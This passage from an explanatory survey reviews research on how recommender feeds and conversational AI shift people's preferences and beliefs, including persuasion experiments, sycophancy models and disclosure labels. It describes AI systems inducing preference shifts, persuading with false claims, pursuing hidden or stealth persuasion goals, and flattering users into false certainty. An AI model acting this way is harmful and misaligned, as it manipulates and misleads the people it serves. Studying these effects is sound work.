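So far we have assumed that the user's tastes are fixed. In practice, her response to one screen helps determine the next, and what she sees may change what she wants. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, an early statement of this problem, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that a system optimised for long-term engagement has an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

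A test of this idea used simulated users. Each screen changes a user's beliefs about what the feed will offer in future, and her preferences then drift towards ones that such a feed would satisfy. Some tastes also make users' choices easier to predict, so a recommender can gain by moving people towards those tastes.

Carroll and colleagues scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: those the users held at the time, those they held originally, and those they would have developed with a random feed.

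| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored best on ordinary engagement measures, but its users ended up choosing items that had no value under their original preferences. The recommender that planned only one step ahead also shifted preferences, though less, so making a system short-sighted does not prevent this.

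These results show that an incentive to shift users' preferences can affect what a recommender does, but they don't measure how strong that incentive is on real platforms. The researchers built the simulation so that shifting preferences would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways.

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms offers some evidence of the loop. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed a 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded videos telling people to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these videos higher for a random tenth of its users, until each user had received one. In a sample of 200,000 users, half of them from the campaign group, the campaign raised late-night use by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%.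 Engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the videos revealed an interest in celebrity content, and the recommender then supplied more of it. The effect is large given that only 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. The study measured users' attention but not their beliefs.

### Experiments on feelings

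Several experiments have compared engagement ranking with other ways of ordering a feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected posts for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Each user rated, in random order, the first ten posts from the platform's engagement ranking and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed.

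Posts from the engagement ranking expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much ratings vary). They also expressed more hostility to political opponents, by 0.24 SD, and made users feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17 SD. Users rated the political posts in the engagement ranking as less worth seeing than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 SD, so the algorithm was not simply giving them what they would have asked for.

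Ranking the same posts by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but almost entirely because it removed posts from the other side. A feed can therefore become both more pleasant and less representative. The study covers only exposure and immediate reactions to single posts, so it cannot show whether those reactions last.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week in the summer of 2024, moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes either down or up. Participants who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Anger changed by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4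 while people were reading, but neither effect was detectable in a survey afterwards. Three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The experiment shows that selecting what people see can change how they feel about their political opponents without their noticing, but it did not test their knowledge of facts.

A longer trial found a smaller effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. Some promoted constructive posts, and one added news from 95 credible outlets. Together they reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms,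 and their time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day. The browser extension that applied the rankings worked only on desktop computers, so it missed what people saw on their phones.

### Experiments on opinions and facts

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, come closer to measuring beliefs. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. Some people had to switch and others kept the feed they already used. The table shows the effects of switching, in percentage points.

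| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the changes in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

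The last row may explain why the effects were so uneven. The algorithm showed people more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. Some users began to follow the conservative activists it showed them, and those follows continue to shape their feeds after the algorithm is switched off. However, the results for switching it on come from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

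Selection neglect would produce a shift like this, but so would correct updating by someone who trusted the feed. The opinions also concern questions with no agreed correct answer, so there is no Bayesian posterior to compare them with.

In experiments around the 2020 election, researchers changed Facebook and Instagram feeds by putting posts in chronological order, reducing reshared posts, or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources. They found no effect on political attitudes. This may be partly because people still follow the accounts the algorithm led them to after it is turned off, as Gauthier and colleagues found.

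Most studies also find no effect on factual beliefs. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, even the ranking that added news did not improve people's knowledge of the news. According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), another experiment cut exposure to untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram by about 70% for more than 15,000 users over three months. It had no measurable effect on belief in false claims, even among those who had previously seen the most misinformation. Garrett's *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (2026) used two large panels with records of people's online activity and found no significant link between using any of four platforms and becoming worse at telling true claims from false ones. That study was observational, so it is weaker evidence about cause and effect.

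These null results count against the idea that feeds lead people to believe falsehoods. They are weaker evidence about cases like the shop's page, where every review was genuine, because removing unreliable sources does not test the effect of showing only true items that favor one side. None of these field experiments tested that directly. A direct test would give people different selections of true items about a question with a known answer, tell them how the platform made the selection, and measure their beliefs.

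The experiments also changed feeds for too few people to affect what others post. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that people learn from engagement ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the information available to everyone. An experiment's treatment and control groups both draw on that changed information, so comparing them misses the effect.

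## Conversational AI: how far it moves beliefs, and by what means

The largest opinion shift in the feed experiments was about seven percentage points, after seven weeks. A conversation with an AI model moves people by about ten points on a 100-point scale in under ten minutes, at least when researchers pay them to take part. The model also receives the user's view before it replies, so it can argue against that view or echo it.

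### What a short conversation does

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the average version of the system moved people 9.4 points towards the side it argued for. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

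The researchers also measured how much various changes to the system added.

| Change to the system | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| Picking each reply for its predicted effect (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Picking each reply for its predicted effect (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
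| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

For the second and third rows, the researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the user's opinion. At every turn the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-source model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. A sender can therefore become much more persuasive without a large model or a theory of anyone's updating errors.

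Personalisation added little, at most one point, even when the system knew the user's initial rating, reasons for it and demographic details. User profiles also made no clear difference in Shen and colleagues' experiment on hidden goals. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) suggests that a chatbot may gain more by secretly adapting to a user's physiological signals, but it covers only 96 conversations. So far, little evidence supports the fear that chatbots persuade mainly by finding each person's weak spot.

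### Champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. The strongest group was 56 debaters, four of them world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and earned a bonus based on how they did relative to the AI. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

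| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% in the human groups.

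The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

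Chatbots have also shifted voters' views of candidates in real elections. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes experiments in which David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot that promoted one candidate or the other. In the United States, more than 2,000 people took part before the 2024 election. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of the political adverts that researchers tested in the previous two elections. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland in 2025.

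*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that AI was more persuasive than campaign adverts, in experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

### Facts, true and false

In the 2025 experiments, telling the AI to rely on facts made it more persuasive than telling it to use storytelling, appeals to the user's moral values or any other strategy tested. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions of the system.

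*Just the Facts* (2026) tested this more directly, in conversations meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. A chatbot that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version. Only a chatbot that had to persuade without evidence did much worse. The number of claims mattered less here. A version told to be brief wrote half as many words and made a third fewer claims, yet lowered belief by 13.8 points.

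Systems that made more claims often made more false ones. Across the 2025 experiments, 81% of claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they began by disagreeing. They also estimate that 30% of its claims would be false, compared with 16% for the average system.

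The false claims were probably a by-product of this approach rather than the reason it worked. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims did not hurt persuasion either. In the experiment with the debaters, true and false claims had about the same association with changes of opinion. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was also almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

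### Actions that do not follow beliefs

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could also get people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

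In these experiments, moving beliefs further did not produce more action, contrary to the standard model of persuasion, in which the receiver acts when her belief crosses a threshold. Across 15 versions of the system in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. In the second, the facts-and-evidence strategy was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures, although it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. A mixture of all the strategies, including emotional appeals and concrete plans for when to act, raised it by 23.7 points.

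Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Many of those signers probably needed prompting to sign more than they needed persuading. Theories of updating errors don't explain these signatures, because the chatbot had little need to change what the signers believed.

The AI was also better than professionals at raising money. In the study that included canvassers, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the charity's former canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

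### Outside the paid survey

All these experiments recruited people who had agreed to talk. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that persuasion has two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. A chatbot four times as persuasive as an advert changes opinion less overall if it reaches fewer than a quarter as many people.

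Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conversations where users choose the topics. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots for eight weeks. The first argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade. The other two were ordinary chatbots, but users of one also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

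| Form of persuasion | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change on a yes-or-no question about the policy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. The result could mean that covert arguments are weak, or that users seldom raised the policy. If one in ten users had raised it and the covert argument had moved them as far as the open conversation did, the average effect over all users would have been only 0.036. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how often users raised the policy and how far those users moved.

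Evidence from real campaigns is thin. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) finds no sign that persuasive AI has worked outside experiments. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that some campaigns used AI to exchange text messages with voters before the 2026 midterm elections, mostly to hear their views but sometimes to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the long, fact-filled conversations that work best may be hard to achieve when participants aren't paid.

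This limit on reach applies much less to advice that people ask for. Few users want to argue about economic policy, but people who want help choosing a book start the conversation themselves. This is one reason the hidden sales goals that Salvi and colleagues tested are a more practical threat. Kalla's result is therefore reassuring about politics, but we can learn little from it about questions of health or money, which users raise themselves.

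### Sensible learning or an updating error?

None of these experiments compared people's new opinions with a Bayesian posterior, and most of the issues, like those in the study of X's feed, had no such posterior to calculate. The results are consistent with at least three explanations.

One explanation is that people respond sensibly to information they lacked. The importance of facts supports this, as does the finding in the petition experiments that the versions people said they learned most from also changed attitudes most. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that convictions changed slowly even after repeated AI arguments, and that people who like thinking more were among those who moved more. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots mainly persuade people who don't think.

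The equal effect of true and false claims is weaker evidence against this explanation than it seems. Someone who cannot check a claim during a conversation has to judge it by its source. If four in five of the source's claims are true, she can reasonably give all of them the same weight. She may still end up further from the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it.

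Diminishing returns to extra claims are also consistent with both biased and unbiased updating. In the debaters' experiment, the slowed AI made 12 claims and moved people by about 9.7 points, or 0.8 points per claim. The unrestricted AI made 25 more claims and moved people only 4.2 points further, or 0.17 points per extra claim. People who respond too little to the quantity of evidence would produce this pattern, but so would people who correctly notice that the later claims overlap with the earlier ones.

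A different explanation is that people treat one-sided evidence as balanced. Suppose there are ten facts about a policy, six suggesting that it works and four suggesting that it doesn't. Each fact has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in the direction it supports, and a user starts at 50%. All ten facts together justify a 69% belief that the policy works. A chatbot that supports the policy tells her only the six favourable facts, all of them true. If she treats them as all the evidence there is, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 six times and becomes 92% sure. AIhub quotes a similar warning about the election experiments, that arguments built on accurate claims can mislead by leaving things out.

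As with the shop's reviews, neglecting this selection is an updating error only if she knows how the chatbot picks its facts. Participants in open persuasion experiments could usually see that the model was arguing for one side but did not know how many opposing facts it had left out.

People may also argue less with an AI than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said that an AI's position was fixed or that it had no real opinions, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind.

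Arguing less with a chatbot would bring a user closer to Bayes' rule if her initial belief already reflected her objections, because raising them again would count them twice. But if she argues to test the chatbot's claims, staying silent leads her to give weak claims too much weight. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that these conversations can reduce conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognise the AI as AI.

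An experiment could separate the three explanations by using a question with a known answer and facts of known strength. In the example with ten facts, researchers would tell some users that there are ten facts and that the chatbot leaves out every unfavourable one. Users who respond sensibly would lower their belief from 92% to 69%, while those with selection neglect would stay near 92%. Researchers could also tell some users that the same messages came from a person, to see how much of the persuasion depends on reluctance to argue with a machine. This test would be more informative if they also counted users' objections.

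*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) measured counterarguing among 1,500 people and found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion. This suggests that some users had not allowed for the chatbot's motive but could do so once they knew about it. Information is the best-supported cause of the shifts in belief so far, but nobody has established whether people discount one-sided information enough.

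### When the assistant follows the user

An assistant can also strengthen a belief the user already holds through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy can arise from training on users' ratings, because people tend to rate agreement highly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a 2025 test in which models agreed with a user's wrong answer 64% of the time on average. In another test, models abandoned a correct answer in 15% of cases after the user disagreed.

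Assistants sometimes stand by their answers when users disagree. MIT Sloan describes a study of Boston Consulting Group employees in which the more the employees challenged a model, the more strongly it defended its original answer.

A sycophantic assistant, like the ranking software that only counts clicks, has no particular belief to promote. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) show that it can still make a user certain of something false. They wanted to explain why some people became convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. The Human Line Project, a support group, has recorded almost 300 such cases. These reports cannot show how often this happens or whether the chatbot caused it, so a model of the mechanism is useful.

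In their model, a user starts at even odds between a true claim and a false one. Each round has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, choosing each claim with a probability equal to her belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. It reports one fact to her.
4. She updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that it chose the fact at random, so each fact has a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

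An impartial chatbot reports a fact supporting the false claim 40% of the time. If a user says she believes that claim, a sycophantic chatbot that reports only true facts will report one supporting it whenever at least one of its two facts does, which happens 64% of the time. If she says she believes the true claim, it reports a fact supporting the false one only when both facts do, which happens 16% of the time.

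At even odds, these two cases average to 40%, the same as for an impartial chatbot. But once she is more than 71% sure of the false claim, she voices it so often that the next fact is more likely to support it than not. She becomes over 99% sure once she has heard twelve more facts for the false claim than against it. Chandra and colleagues simulated 100 rounds, but the last column below applies the model's numbers to a conversation with no time limit.

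| Chatbot | Supports the false claim after she voices it | Supports the false claim after she voices the true one | Users who ever become 99% sure of the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Sycophantic, true facts only | 64% | 16% | 15% |
| Sycophantic, invents facts | 100% | 0% | 50% |

If the truthful chatbot is sycophantic in only 60% of its replies and impartial in the rest, the figure in the last column is about 8%. Chandra and colleagues cite sycophancy rates of 50% to 70% for leading models.

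The user in this model updates without error but misunderstands how the chatbot selects its facts, so by the definition used here the chatbot harms her without exploiting her. Underinference would slow the spiral, because with a β of 0.53 she would need a surplus of 22 facts instead of 12.

If she knew that the truthful chatbot was always sycophantic, she would give a fact that agreed with her a likelihood ratio of only 1.31. She would give a fact that contradicted her a ratio of 2.25, because the chatbot reports such a fact only when both of the facts it has contradict her. Under Bayes' rule, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false claim would then be at most 1 in 99. Chandra and colleagues find that users who only suspect sycophancy, and must estimate its degree as they go, spiral less often than users who don't suspect it, but remain vulnerable.

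### Confidence without discovery

Batista and Griffiths study a chatbot that generates examples to fit the user's guess. They prove that if users treat these examples as unbiased evidence, they tend to become more confident in their guesses, but their beliefs do not move towards the truth on average.

An experiment with 557 people tested this using a well-known puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence and received another example. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" and then sees 8, 10 and 12 feels more confident, but the example fits both rules. If she saw 2, 8 and 14 instead, she would have to drop her guess.

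| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the true rule | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Unspecified, with instructions to praise the participant | 11.8% |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot reduced discovery and inflated confidence about as much as the one told to confirm guesses. The difference between confirming and contradicting examples was too small to rule out chance, so the clearest evidence is the comparison with random examples. More people in the random group left before giving a final confidence rating (16%, versus 2% in the confirming group), which makes the results on confidence less certain than those on discovery.

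Sycophancy also affects personal judgments. Batista and Griffiths describe experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated themselves 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions.

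The preference for sycophantic AI persists over longer periods. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI for several weeks. The conversations felt good at the time but did not make them more intellectually humble or closer to the people in their lives. When participants could choose, most picked the sycophantic AI over more balanced ones. They did so because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

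*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports long-term studies at the UK's AI Security Institute in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less, so enjoyment may not be what keeps them coming back. Attachment was strongest when the AI made moderate rather than intense efforts to build a relationship.

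## Disclosure, labels and warnings: what informing the receiver achieves

A disclosure helps a receiver who lacks a fact, but a receiver with an updating error may already have the fact and use it badly. The judge with base-rate neglect knew that 30% of defendants are guilty, but she convicted on a result that justified only a 39.6% belief in guilt. A notice repeating the 30% figure would not have stopped her.

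What a disclosure can correct therefore depends on what it reveals.

| What the disclosure reveals | What it could correct | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker is an AI | The belief that a person wrote the message | Every updating error |
| Who pays | Misplaced trust in the sender | Misreading the strength of evidence |
| What the sender is trying to achieve | Failing to ask why the sender chose this message | Not knowing how much he left out |
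| How the sender selected the items | Selection neglect | Base-rate neglect, conservatism |
| Several items share one source | Correlation neglect | Selection neglect |
| The base rate | A mistaken prior | Base-rate neglect |

The wording of a disclosure also matters. Suppose a bad product has 200 reviews, 80 of them positive, and its page shows five of the positive ones. The reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the product is good, and she ignores how the reviews were selected unless a note prompts her to think about it.

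| Note on the page | Her belief that the product is good |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| "We may choose which reviews to show" | 54% |
| "We show only positive reviews" | 50% |
| "80 of this product's 200 reviews are positive" | Almost 0% |

The second row assumes the note makes her think there is an even chance that the shop hides negative reviews. The two notes about selection remove her false confidence but leave her knowing little more than she did before she opened the page. Only the count gives her the evidence the shop withheld.

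### Labels that say "AI"

The most common proposal is to label AI-written text. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

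The messages moved support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label changed this effect by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). Participants had noticed the labels, since 92% of those who saw one believed it. However, the label described the model as an expert, which may have offset some distrust. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages beforehand.

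*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result for conversations. GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. Some were told they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. The drop did not differ significantly between the two groups. Only 45% of the "expert" group clearly thought the expert was human, but excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

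A later experiment, by contrast, found that an AI label made a chatbot less persuasive. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had expected the label to help, because people might feel less threatened by a machine. Their 554 participants believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the replies. Confidence in these theories fell by 7.1 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 12.9 among those who thought they were talking to a human. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral, which statistically accounted for about two thirds of the gap. The researchers had excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so those who remained in that group may have been unusually trusting. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when the subject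 is their health, and that the public has become warier of AI.

Even if knowing that a source is an AI sometimes matters, a label can't have much effect on people who already know. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment with 1,500 British adults in which at least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI, including the group that saw no label. Almost 30% of the group without a label falsely remembered seeing one. A prominent label based on the EU's official design left the chatbot's effect practically unchanged, at 13.1 points compared with 12.6 without a label.

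Labeling images is different from labeling text. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood because it would be hard to take without one. An image generator can produce the picture either way, so the label should push its likelihood ratio towards 1. A label on a written argument doesn't indicate whether its factual claims are true, because that doesn't depend on who wrote them.

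Earlier research on labels had mixed results, partly because many studies asked people to rate messages instead of measuring whether the messages changed their minds. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes several experiments in which people rated a source as less competent, or an argument as less persuasive, once they knew it came from an AI. Such ratings don't reliably show how much people were influenced. In *Sensed but Not Told*, participants rated a chatbot as less persuasive after learning that it had been secretly adapting to them, but their attitudes moved about as much as before. The researchers always revealed the adaptation halfway through the session, so fatigue or boredom could also explain the lower ratings.

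### Stating the goal

*Toward Meaningful Transparency* also tested a fuller disclosure. A third group saw the AI label and a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions. The card explained that the chatbot had been told to change their opinion and to hide this goal, and it stated which position the chatbot would argue for. The chatbot, GPT-5.6-terra, was not told who had seen the card. It moved this group by 6.3 points, half as far as the other groups.

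All three groups knew from the start that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy. They could have predicted that its arguments would be one-sided, but the effect halved only when the card explicitly stated the goal. This suggests that many people knew the source but did not allow enough for its motives, which is the mistake Guan measured. The evidence is not conclusive, because the card also disclosed the method and the concealment, and an order to hide something would make most people suspicious.

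People who saw the card looked harder for flaws in the arguments. They did not leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than the group without the card. They judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, so a campaign has good reason not to show such a card voluntarily. The effect may fade as people get used to seeing the card.

A warning can work even if it doesn't tell people what the AI is trying to persuade them of. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short paragraph before a conversation with GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5. The paragraph explained that language models can be instructed to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. Warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (confidence interval 37% to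 59%), and trust in AI did not fall significantly. In the second of the two experiments, adding which way the model would argue to the general warning had no measurable additional effect.

The 48% figure is an average of percentage reductions. Averaged in points, the warning reduced movement by 2.1 on a 100-point scale, a quarter of the 8.4 points that people moved without a warning. The apparent size of the effect therefore depends on how the results are combined, but by either measure a few sentences of warning made a noticeable difference.

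### Too little discounting and too much

A smaller shift is an improvement only if the original one was too large. In the earlier example, a chatbot reports six facts in favour of a policy and omits four against it. A user with selection neglect moves from 50% to 92% when she should move to 69%. The right discount would cut her shift by 54%, close to what the warnings achieved. But if the chatbot had omitted nothing, 92% would be correct, and a warning that halved her shift would leave her at 71%. She cannot tell from a general warning which case she is in.

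Warnings do make accurate information less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, for example about rent control or trade deficits. GPT-4.1, instructed to remain truthful, tried to correct it. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The stronger version of this message, which included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, reduced the correction's effect by 28%. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, the share who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. Those who read the stronger message wrote more and argued more, as did the people who saw the card about the campaign.

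Warnings do not work against some forms of influence. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an assistant that suggested slanted ways to finish their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, and warnings before or after the task did not prevent this. According to The Transmitter, most participants considered the suggestions reasonable and balanced. The same suggestions had less influence when people read them as ordinary text. One explanation is that a warning prompts people to discount someone else's argument, whereas these participants had put the argument into their own words.

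The closest test of disclosing a rate comes from a medical task. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, told participants what percentage of an AI's recommendations were wrong, framed either as the AI's accuracy or as its risk of error. The risk framing did more to stop them from following incorrect advice. An accuracy of 80% and an error rate of 20% are the same fact, so a Bayesian would respond to them identically. A company that must publish a rate but can choose how to frame it therefore has some control over the disclosure's effect.

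### What people infer from silence

In theory, a sender who can prove how good his product is should disclose almost everything, even if no law requires it. Suppose hotels have hygiene grades from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each hotel can publish its grade or say nothing. Hotels with a 5 publish. Guests should then expect the silent hotels to average 2.5, so hotels with a 4 gain by publishing too. The same reasoning applies to hotels with a 3 and then a 2, until only hotels with a 1 stay silent and guests can infer their grade.

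Now suppose guests learn nothing from a hotel's silence and assume it has the average grade of 3. Hotels with a 1 or a 2 will stay silent. Their true average is 1.5, so guests overestimate them by a grade and a half on average.

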